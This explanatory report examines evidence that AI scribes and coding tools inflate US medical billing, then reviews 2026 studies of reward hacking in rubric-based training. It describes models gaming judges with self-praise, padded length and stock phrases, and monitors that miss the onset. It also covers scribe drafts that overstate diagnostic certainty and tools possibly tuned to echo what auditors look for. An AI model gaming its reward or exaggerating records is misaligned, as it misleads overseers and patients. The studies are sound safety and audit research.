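The association's second study, from September 2026, covers more conditions. Niasse (2026) reports in the Reuters article *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* that more complex billing added $942 million to the insurers' hospital costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. That is a little under $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people they cover. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, or about 70 percent of the increase.

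Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and those for excess acid in the body by 33 percent. Anemia codes also increased, without a matching rise in transfusions. The News International's *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026) adds that the share of all hospital stays classed as complex rose from 37 to 40 percent.

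According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association argues that many of these secondary diagnoses can be based on a single laboratory value, which makes them well suited to detection by AI. This explains how AI could have caused the increase but is not evidence that it did. Crespin and colleagues found a large rise in the most severe stays between 2011 and 2019, before hospitals had generative AI, so some growth would probably have continued without it.

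The association's own staff have made more cautious claims about AI than those in the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, told CNBC that many factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

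### Office visits at higher levels

Scribes may have more effect on office visits, because doctors bill for these on a five-level scale. The level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took, and a fuller note can justify a higher level.

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the market research company Trilliant Health, examined claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. It reports that between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits coded at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established patients. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5 to 80.0 percent.

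The study has no control group, and most of the period it covers came before AI scribes were common. New rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose the level of a visit, placing less weight on the patient's history and physical exam. An earlier Trilliant analysis of physicians' offices generally provides a rough comparison: the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise covers only one of the two top levels, so much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without scribes.

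Holmgren and colleagues at UCSF, the University of California's health campus in San Francisco, ran a better-designed study. They compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, using nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Adopters billed 5.8 percent more relative value units, the measure of work that Medicare uses to set doctors' fees. The difference was worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. A private gift partly funded the study.

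Adopters also saw 2.8 percent more patients. Dividing one increase by the other gives the change per visit:

1.058 / 1.028 = 1.029

About half of the increase came from extra visits and half from more billed work per visit. The increase per visit could reflect extra services, more complete coding or exaggerated coding. Holmgren notes that the study doesn't show whether doctors did more or only coded differently. The physicians were also volunteers at a single health system, and those who chose to use a scribe may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their billing.

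Insurers denied the two groups' claims equally often. UCSF reasonably takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. But the denial rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because an insurer that checks a claim against the note will accept a false diagnosis if the note contains it.

A larger study of five academic medical centers, including UCSF, found a smaller gain. Visits rose by 1.7 percent, according to mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*. Vendors' case studies tend to find much larger gains.

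| Source | Basis of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five medical centers, in mHealthSpot | About 1,800 scribe users among more than 8,500 doctors | About $2,000 |
| UCSF | 698 adopters and 867 non-adopters | About $3,000 |
| McLeod Health, a health system | Case study of one vendor, Suki | About $12,000 |
| A scribe vendor cited by Wennberg and colleagues | The vendor's own marketing | $13,000 |

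According to a report by the research firm KLAS, summarized by HIT Consultant, McLeod gained $1,004 per provider per month as its billing shifted toward higher visit levels. Vendors have good reason to publicize the customers with the largest gains, so the two larger estimates are probably a poor guide to the average.

In October 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute reported that scribes and billing tools are raising health care costs. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) mentions that one health system in the report earned $1,004 more per provider per month. This is the same number as McLeod's, so it probably comes from the same case study and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

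Peterson's other evidence comes from people in the industry. Axios reports that insurers and health care providers in a Peterson working group agreed that coding intensity had risen. According to Advisory Board (2026), Caroline Pearson, who directs the institute, said that investors, insurers and providers had all told it privately that scribes were responsible. Insurers would be expected to say this, but providers have little to gain from admitting it, so their statements are stronger evidence. Even so, their agreement that coding has increased doesn't show how many of the codes are right.

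### When a draft sounds too certain

Unlike the billing studies, a study by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, examined what AI scribes write. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) reports that the researchers compared AI drafts with the notes clinicians signed, using 62,811 pairs of note sections from two scribe products in outpatient clinics. The researchers listed 536 hedging terms, such as "possibly", and tracked where clinicians added, removed or replaced them.

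Clinicians added hedging to plain statements more often than they removed it. When they replaced one hedging term with another, they tended to choose a less certain one. The researchers infer that clinicians found the drafts too definite. The pattern held for both products, although most sections had no such changes.

This matters because an outpatient coder may not report a diagnosis that the doctor only suspects. If a doctor tells a patient that her breathlessness could be a sign of heart failure, the note should read "possible heart failure", and the coder should report breathlessness. If the draft reads "heart failure" and the doctor signs it unchanged, the coder will report heart failure. In the earlier Medicare Advantage example, that diagnosis added 0.30 to a member's risk score and $300 to the plan's monthly payment, so leaving out "possible" would bring the plan an extra $3,600 a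 year. The omission matters much less in a hospital, where coders can report suspected diagnoses.

Many of the edits would not have affected a code. The most common single substitution changed "likely" to "possibly", and an outpatient coder should reject a diagnosis with either word. The study supports the idea that scribes overstate certainty, but it didn't measure how many overconfident drafts doctors signed without correcting them, or whether any led to a false code. It also covered one health system and didn't report separately on the part of the note that contains the diagnosis.

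Doctors can prevent these errors by reading the drafts closely, but that uses up some of the time a scribe saves, and saving time is the main reason to use one. GAO cites a study in which scribes saved clinicians two minutes per appointment.

### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated. It argues that hospital patients are older and sicker than they used to be, that milder cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that changes in coding rules have led to more specific diagnoses. It also points out that doctors and hospitals have a legal duty to code correctly.

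Some of these explanations are plausible for hospitals in general but fit the childbirth data poorly. The average age of new mothers did not rise much in three years, and nearly all births still happen in hospitals. The change in rules for office visits is a good objection to Trilliant's study, but it doesn't apply to hospital stays.

The AHA's main statistic is that hospitals' case mix index rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. The AHA calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are, but the index is calculated from the codes, so it would have risen just as much if hospitals had only changed their coding.

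The makers of the tools say that their products correct years of incomplete documentation and that the billing system is at fault, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. This defense is more convincing than the argument about sicker patients. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, a representative of Riverside Health, a health system that uses the scribe Abridge, says that doctors often write their notes long after a visit and forget some of what they discussed. Recording the visit avoids this problem, and the anemia data also suggest that some hospitals used to undercode.

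Trilliant agrees that its findings probably reflect earlier undercoding. It argues that fraud is unlikely because it would have required a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. That argument is weak because hospitals that face the same prices have the same reason to code more heavily, and each can act on it without coordinating with the others. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, is more cautious in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. She says the tools are better at following billing rules and may be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how their makers tune them.

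Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that others make no difference to the patient's care. The second kind isn't clearly either upcoding or better documentation. A mild, temporary anemia may be real, for example, but coders should report a secondary diagnosis only if it affected care. That rule is easy to meet because extra monitoring can count, so a hospital could follow it and still charge more for a condition that cost almost nothing to treat.

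The AHA also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. Several companies that complain about hospitals' coding have told investors or regulators that their own members are getting sicker, which helps justify higher payments to the insurers. A private Medicare plan can profit from a scribe, because a diagnosis in an outpatient note can raise the member's risk score. Insurers' financial interest is a good reason to distrust their estimates, but it doesn't show that the hospitals' codes are correct.

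### Which studies could settle it

The three main explanations predict different results, if researchers can see more than the claims. For anemia after childbirth, they would look like this:

| Explanation | Blood tests of all new mothers | Added codes that meet clinical criteria | Codes when a hospital adopts the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | Get worse | Most | No change |
| Earlier undercoding | Stay the same | Most | Rise |
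| Upcoding | Stay the same | Few | Rise |

The last column requires the date when each hospital or doctor started using the tool. Researchers could then compare early adopters with later ones, after checking that both groups had followed the same trend beforehand. Random assignment would be better, because any difference between the groups might otherwise come from the enthusiasm of those who volunteered to go first. A health system that can't give everyone an AI scribe at once could choose the first users by lottery.

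Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that the tool raises coding. To tell whether the added codes correct earlier undercoding or are upcoding, researchers also have to check them against clinical criteria by reading charts and laboratory results. The Blue Cross insurer did this at one hospital system. A fairer review would draw a random sample of codes from many hospitals, before and after adoption, and hide from the reviewers which codes came from AI.

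A more direct method would be to document and code the same visits twice. Suppose 500 patients agree to have their visits recorded. The doctor writes a note as usual, the AI scribe drafts another, and independent coders assign codes to both. A panel of clinicians then uses the recording and the test results to decide which codes are right. The numbers below are invented.

| | Doctors' notes | AI drafts |
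|---|---|---|
| Correct codes, out of 1,000 | 800 | 950 |
| False codes | 20 | 90 |
| Total codes | 820 | 1,040 |

Billing data would show only that AI added 220 codes. The panel's decisions show that 150 of them corrected earlier omissions and 70 were false. Both sides in the dispute would be partly right, and an insurer could price each group of codes to work out whether it was overpaying.

Researchers should also check whether a coding tool ever removes codes. An accurate tool would delete some unsupported diagnoses as well as add missing ones, while a tool tuned for revenue might only add codes.

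### When one system writes both the note and the code

Audits of medical records, including RADV, check the code against the note. This catches coders who report more than the doctor wrote, though the check was never fully independent because doctors can also write down false diagnoses. That protection largely disappears when one system drafts the note and suggests the code, because if the system misunderstands the visit, its mistake will appear in both.

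Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits a month, and its coders wrongly report heart failure for 40 of them, where the doctors' notes mention only breathlessness. An auditor who rereads the notes finds all 40 errors and reports an error rate of 4 percent. The clinic then buys an AI system that writes both the notes and the codes. It turns "possible heart failure" into "heart failure" in 40 notes, and the doctors sign them. The auditor now finds a supporting sentence for every code and reports an error rate of zero, although the clinic still reports 40 false codes.

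The error could be deliberate. A vendor that earns more when its customers do could tune the system to use the phrases that auditors look for. An auditor could not tell from the finished note whether such a phrase was written honestly.

An auditor therefore needs a record that the system did not write, most obviously the recording of the visit. Trilliant argues that AI scribes make coding easier to audit because they leave a digital record of every visit. But GAO found that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits how far even the health care provider can check them. Keeping every recording would create privacy risks, so a provider might instead keep a random sample for a fixed period, with the patients' consent.

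Recordings also omit what a doctor sees on an X-ray or decides without speaking, so the auditor needs test results and prescriptions as well.

The original AI draft would also be useful. The Irvine researchers could study doctors' corrections only because they had both versions of each note. An auditor with both could see which diagnoses the AI added and which the doctor changed. A low rate of corrections would be hard to interpret, though, because it could mean the drafts were accurate or nobody was reading them.

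### Insurers' own AI

Insurers have responded with their own automation. According to Advisory Board, many now look for doctors who bill unusually often for level 4 and 5 visits, and pay for those visits at one level lower. The difference averages about $50 per visit. The AHA complains that some insurers use automated rules to do this without reading the medical records. Chalker told CNBC that Blue Cross companies also use AI to review claims, but that a qualified clinician reviews any denial made on clinical grounds.

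Automatic cuts cost little to administer but are imprecise. Suppose a doctor bills 100 visits at level 5, of which 80 are correct and 20 should have been level 4. Lowering all 100 by one level saves the insurer $5,000, but only $1,000 was overpaid. The doctor loses $4,000 of legitimate income unless she appeals. She also has a new reason to code as heavily as possible, since the insurer will cut her payment anyway. HIT Consultant reports Peterson's concern that such cuts may most harm small and rural providers that have not adopted AI.

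The AHA says insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal, but it doesn't give a reversal rate. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret, because doctors are most likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

Evidence on the accuracy of hospitals' tools is also thin, and GAO found few independent studies. It cites one developer's claim that its software coded with more than 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital health system. HCC Buddy mentions a study in which AI got 91.5 percent of procedure codes right but only 23.9 percent of ICD-10 diagnosis codes. The most common error in the diagnosis codes was the wrong side of the body. These figures may differ mostly because the tasks did. Neither source shows how many errors raised a payment, which matters more to an insurer than the total number of errors, since confusing left and right seldom changes the payment but adding heart failure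 usually does.

The AI tool that CMS plans to give its RADV coders could help the agency get through its audit backlog. But if the tool reads only the records that plans submit, it will accept a false diagnosis in an AI-written note for the same reason a human coder would.

Peterson's participants also described "bot wars", in which the two sides' systems send claims and objections back and forth. Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* reports that the volume of transactions has grown. If each side buys better software mainly to counter the other's, both will spend more without learning whether the patient had the disease.

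## Experiments in which AI models are trained or steered against fixed criteria

Billing data show how coding changed after hospitals and doctors adopted AI tools, but not how a tool would have coded the same visits under different instructions. Researchers can test this in an experiment by running one model on the same notes under several instructions. They can also train the same model several times, changing only the judge that grades its answers.

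### One note, several defensible sets of codes

Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, asked how much of a coding tool's apparent error is a difference in convention. The researchers, mostly from Amazon, started with 110 outpatient notes that two teams of coders had coded independently. Agreement between the teams averaged 73 percent, measured as the number of codes both teams used divided by the number that either used.

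Two clinical coders then checked whether the note could support each code. They accepted 90 percent of one team's codes and 86 percent of the other's. Removing the rejected codes raised agreement only to 77 percent, so most of the disagreement was between codes the reviewers had accepted. For one patient, both teams coded constipation, but at different levels of detail. One team also added a code for not being vaccinated against Covid-19, and the other added quadriplegia. A reviewer found all four codes defensible, but of the two added codes, only quadriplegia raises a Medicare Advantage member's risk score.

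Shing and colleagues call such differences style and describe them with ten scales, each running from 1 to 5. Six concern diagnoses:

| Scale | At 1 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Main complaint only | Every documented problem |
| Inference | Only diagnoses the note names | Diagnoses inferred from tests, drugs or context |
| Administrative codes | None | All that apply |
| Specificity | Always the unspecified code | The most specific code one can infer |
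| Management | Only conditions whose treatment changed | Any documented condition |
| Other illnesses | Only those central to the visit | All that the note mentions |

The other four concern procedure codes. They cover how much evidence to require, whether to pick the lowest defensible or the highest supportable visit level, how freely to add billing modifiers, and how many diagnoses to link to a procedure.

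A language model scored each data source on these scales by comparing a sample of notes with the codes people had assigned. The researchers averaged the scores, turned them into written instructions and placed these before each new note. A score of 3 on the first scale, for example, became an instruction to code the main complaint and any problem the doctor dealt with that day. The coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, received no extra training.

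The accuracy measure was the F1 score, which is twice the number of matching codes divided by the total number of codes on both lists. If the human list has four codes, the model's list has six, and three codes match, the score is 6/10, or 60 on a 100-point scale.

| Source of notes | No style instruction | Matching style | All scales at 1 | All scales at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
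| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| Shared notes, first team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| Shared notes, second team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

An instruction that matched the source's style raised the score by up to 26 points, and an instruction to code as broadly as possible lowered it by up to 21. But on hospital discharge summaries, the matching instruction didn't help, and the most cautious one lowered the score by 38 points. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, designed for outpatient notes with about two codes each, do not suit records with more than fourteen codes.

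An accuracy figure for a coding tool therefore depends partly on whether the tool follows the same conventions as the answer key. This makes vendors' accuracy claims hard to compare. Audits that check codes one at a time can also miss differences in convention. Suppose a note could support twelve codes, and a tool with cautious instructions reports four of them while a tool with broad instructions reports ten. An auditor who compares each code with the note will find no errors from either tool, though the second may earn the hospital much more. To detect the difference, the auditor would have to read the instructions or run the tool on a fixed set of notes before and after every update.

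The scales cover more than style. Coding a diagnosis from a laboratory value alone breaks the ICD-10-CM rules, and Shing and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences come close to the limits of compliance. The scales also don't explain the disagreement that motivated the study, because the two teams had nearly identical average profiles but disagreed on about a quarter of their codes. Some of that disagreement may be chance, since a coder might choose differently on another day, but the teams did not code the notes twice to check.

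The experiment does not test payment incentives either. The researchers did not ask why styles differ between sources, and they did not tell the model what any code pays. Their results show how far an instruction can shift coding, but not whether hospitals or vendors write such instructions to raise revenue.

### How a rubric becomes a training signal

An instruction steers a finished model, whereas training changes the model itself. Developers increasingly train models against rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where a program cannot check the answer. In the experiments below, training repeats four steps:

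1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge, which is another language model, marks each answer against the rubric for that question.
3. Software combines the marks into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training algorithm makes answers with an above-average reward more likely in future and the others less likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward like this:

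reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming two warning signs and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that advises emergency care, names one warning sign and doesn't mention antibiotics should get 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7. If the judge mistakenly counts the one warning sign as two, the reward is 1.0. Training then favors this answer as much as a complete one, and more than incomplete answers that the judge scored correctly.

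Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without a matching improvement in the answers. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly. Reward hacking is a form of Goodhart's law, with the judge's scores as the measure.

### The share of new marks that are false

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice on medical questions and twice on scientific ones. Within each field, the two runs differed only in the proxy judge, the cheap model whose marks determine the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked test answers during training but did not affect the reward. On the model's answers before training, the weak judge's marks matched the panel's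 majority on 83 percent of criteria in medicine and 76 percent in science. The strong judge's marks matched it on 92 percent in both fields.

The researchers compared the marks every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the proxy judge counted as met now but had not counted 25 steps earlier, and asked how many of these the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new marks that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new marks

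In a hypothetical test with 1,000 equally weighted criteria, the proxy judge credits 400 at one checkpoint and 430 at the next. Of those 430, the judge had already credited 370 at the first checkpoint, and 60 are new. If the panel rejects 24 of the 60 new ones, the exploitation rate is 40 percent. If it also rejects 50 of the other 370, the error rate for all credited criteria is 74 out of 430, or 17 percent.

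An auditor could calculate the same two rates for a Medicare Advantage plan. Suppose the plan repeats 9,000 diagnosis codes from the previous year and adds 2,000, and the records don't support 5 percent of the repeated codes and 40 percent of the new ones. Overall, 1,250 of the 11,000 codes are unsupported, or about 11 percent. The overall rate is the right one for working out what the plan owes, but the 40 percent rate better reflects the results of its recent search for diagnoses, which the many repeated codes would otherwise hide.

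| Field | Weak proxy judge | Strong proxy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rise is hard to interpret because the rate also goes up when genuine progress slows. If an early interval brings 40 false marks and 60 genuine ones, the rate is 40 percent. If later intervals bring 40 false marks but only 20 genuine ones, the rate is 67 percent, even though false marks are appearing no faster. Progress did slow in medicine, where the panel's score for the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training and then leveled off. But the proxy judge's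 score kept rising after that, so false marks must have been accumulating.

Results on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, support this. The same model improved until step 200, then lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The 15 to 21 percent under the strong judge is weaker evidence of exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical experts on a different set of answers. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the strong proxy judge scored 80.2, the three reference judges between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge 76.3. So when the strong judge and the reference judges disagree, the reference judges are not clearly right. Requiring all three to reject a mark gives some protection, but they agree with one another on more than 95 percent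 of criteria, so they may share mistakes, and some of the new marks counted as exploitation may be correct.

### How judges give false marks

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 marks that a proxy judge gave and the panel unanimously rejected. One language model described what went wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in this table are invented, and the last column gives a comparable mistake in medical coding.

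| Failure | Share | Example | Comparable coding mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36% | The criterion requires a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose | Reporting a secondary diagnosis that the note names but that did not affect care |
| Implied content taken as stated | 35% | The criterion requires a warning about pregnancy, and the answer says only "ask your doctor first" | Coding anemia from a low blood value alone |
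| Loose matching | 29% | The criterion concerns type 1 diabetes, and the answer discusses diabetes in general | Coding a past stroke as a current one |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. This suggests that the same rubric criteria need attention whichever judge applies them. The obvious fix for the first type of error is to split each compound criterion into separate ones, although this can cause a different problem when software adds up the marks.

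### When the rubric leaves failures out

A more accurate judge cannot penalize something that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. The reference judges rated the trained model's answers higher on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers higher on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without it.

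Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. The trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. The answers nearly tripled in average length and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding an error. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of error-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The HCC model has a similar imbalance, since an added diagnosis can raise a plan's payment but never lower it. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these patterns are correlations. They did not retrain the model with more penalties to see whether its answers improved.

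The comparison without a rubric also used criteria. The researchers asked the judges to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, so judges with other priorities might have liked the longer answers better. The overall rating fell by only 0.2 points on the HealthBench questions, compared with 1.0 on the researchers' own questions.

In the main medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which ask whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The paper traces part of the decline to how software adds up the marks.

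When a reward is a sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. If a rubric has ten equal criteria and one is to send the patient to an emergency room, an answer that misses only that one scores 0.9. If the emergency advice instead belongs to a group of three criteria that count only when all three are met, the same answer scores 0.7. Grouping the original criteria like this, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A fuller version, which also voids a group if the answer does something harmful such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. This is still well below the untrained model, which scored well partly because it gave cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria.

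This complicates the fix for compound criteria. Splitting them makes judging easier, but it also gives the model more minor points to earn in place of the important one. A rubric could score the criteria separately but count none of them unless several are met together.

In writing and general dialogue, however, judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model, so rubric-based training can produce real gains.

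The same paper describes a check that requires no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. An auditor could run this test on any scoring scheme before anyone has a stake in the scores. In Medicare, a similar check would be to ask how much a diagnosis code pays and how easily a doctor could add it falsely.

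### When the two scores part

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest picture of a proxy diverging from its goal. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to questions held out of training. The medical questions came from the hardest part of HealthBench.

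At first both scores rose. The reference score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In science, the reference score fell much further, by 21.5 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between the proxy and reference scores is poor evidence of hacking. It grew from 29 to 44 points, so much of it was there from the start and probably reflects a lenient proxy judge. Yang and colleagues rely instead on how the two scores move. Constant leniency would raise the proxy score by the same amount throughout, so it couldn't explain the reference score falling while the proxy score rises.

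The researchers acknowledge that a reference judge could produce that pattern if its own errors changed as the answers changed. A real decline is more likely, because the late answers relied heavily on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer in science hit the length limit.

The direction of the errors is also less informative than in the hospital audits. By the reference judge's standard, the proxy judge at step 600 in medicine wrongly credited 41.5 percent of criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5 percent. Such one-sided errors would suggest a financial motive in a hospital, but here a lenient judge could produce them even if the model had never trained on that judge's scores. An auditor therefore needs a measurement from before training for comparison.

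### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to limit the damage by making the scoring criteria less predictable. At every training step, they randomly removed about 30 or 50 percent of a rubric's criteria and scored all answers to a question on the same remaining ones. A stock opening that satisfies "well organized" on every question then earns marks only on the steps where that criterion is kept.

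| Criteria removed, 8-billion model | Average reference score in medicine, steps 400–600 | Average reference score in science, steps 400–600 | Fall from peak in science by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

The method reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so the gains of 1 and 2 points in medicine could be due to chance. The gains in science are less likely to be. In medicine, removing 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

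Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and the software drops each one 50 percent of the time, both disappear on only 25 percent of steps, and on the rest the model can still earn marks with the shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and the size of the model.

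If Medicare copied the idea by paying for a random half of the HCCs each year and doubling their coefficients to keep total payments the same, a large insurer that cares about average profit would code exactly as before. An unsupported code worth $2,400 would bring $4,800 half of the time and nothing the other half, which still averages $2,400.

Training is different because it proceeds in small steps from limited samples, and noise slows it down. The researchers calculate that dropping criteria at random changes only the scale of the average training signal. It mainly adds noise, especially to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They offer this as an intuition for why the method works but have not established that it is the mechanism.

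### Planting a known fault in the judge

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer from a better judge which marks were false. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided much of this uncertainty by building a fault into the reward themselves:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

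The bonus was 1 if an answer contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained a small model with each feature on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, for eight runs in total. Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the model began to collect the bonus while doing worse on the task. They dated the onset of hacking to when both the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

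Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It could hurt the model's performance. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model began early to exploit some features that had been about as common in good answers as in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, probably because ordinary training discourages features that accompany bad work. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it suggests that the first shortcuts to appear may be ones that look harmless.

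Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI tools could find the onset from the training records. The tools had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and combined scores, but not the ordinary score or the bonus. The most accurate was an AI agent that compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was and searched for the step where it began. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in one run where the shortcut had spread gradually.

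A simpler monitor, which examined samples from one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A sentence of self-praise in one answer means little until a reader sees that hardly any earlier answers had one. The whistleblower case about chart reviews that only added diagnoses involved the same difficulty.

This test was easier than most auditors would face. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison didn't measure false alarms, and each run had only one planted fault. Five of the researchers also labeled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training they came from. All five agreed on the label for 85, which suggests that people can recognize these shortcuts fairly consistently once they know what to look for.

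Self-praise can also raise scores when nobody has deliberately added a bonus for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports on 3,082 training answers that contained phrases claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When a judge rescored them with instructions not to reward such claims alone, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The procedure resembles re-abstraction, but the researchers picked these answers for their suspicious wording, so the drop doesn't measure how inflated scores were in general. Some of the drop may also come from stricter marking.

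### Where the comparison with Medicare holds

In both rubric-based training and Medicare payment, the criteria are fixed in advance, a cheap check covers every case, and a more expensive check covers only a few. Medicare's computers process every claim, while its auditors read only a small sample of records. Yang and colleagues could afford to use their reference judge only for periodic tests, because it cost about 20 times as much as the proxy judge. In both settings, the measure used for training or payment rose faster than at least some of the more independent measures.

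The pressure behind the rise differs from that in Medicare, where hospitals and insurers respond to money and can change their behavior because they expect an audit. The reference judges in these experiments never affected the reward, so they could not deter anything. The experiments are closest to a Medicare in which auditors study the records but never ask for money back.

A developer could change that by letting the reference judge mark a random share of the training answers and deducting a penalty for each false mark. The earlier formula for when an unsupported code pays would then apply more directly than it does to doctors, because training follows the average reward and scruples don't affect it. Rare checks would again need large penalties, which would make training noisier. None of these experiments tried this approach.

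Developers can also save copies of a model during training and release the one from before the decline, whereas CMS cannot return to the coding habits of an earlier year. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose that copy without a panel. They used the probabilities the model assigned to words to measure how far its ordinary answers differed from those it gave when shown the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

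The models' size is another reason for caution. The largest had 32 billion parameters and most had 8 billion or fewer, far below the best systems of late 2026. A more capable model might meet more criteria honestly, or it might find shortcuts that are harder to notice. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, so a developer with a better judge should get results closer to those from the strong judge.

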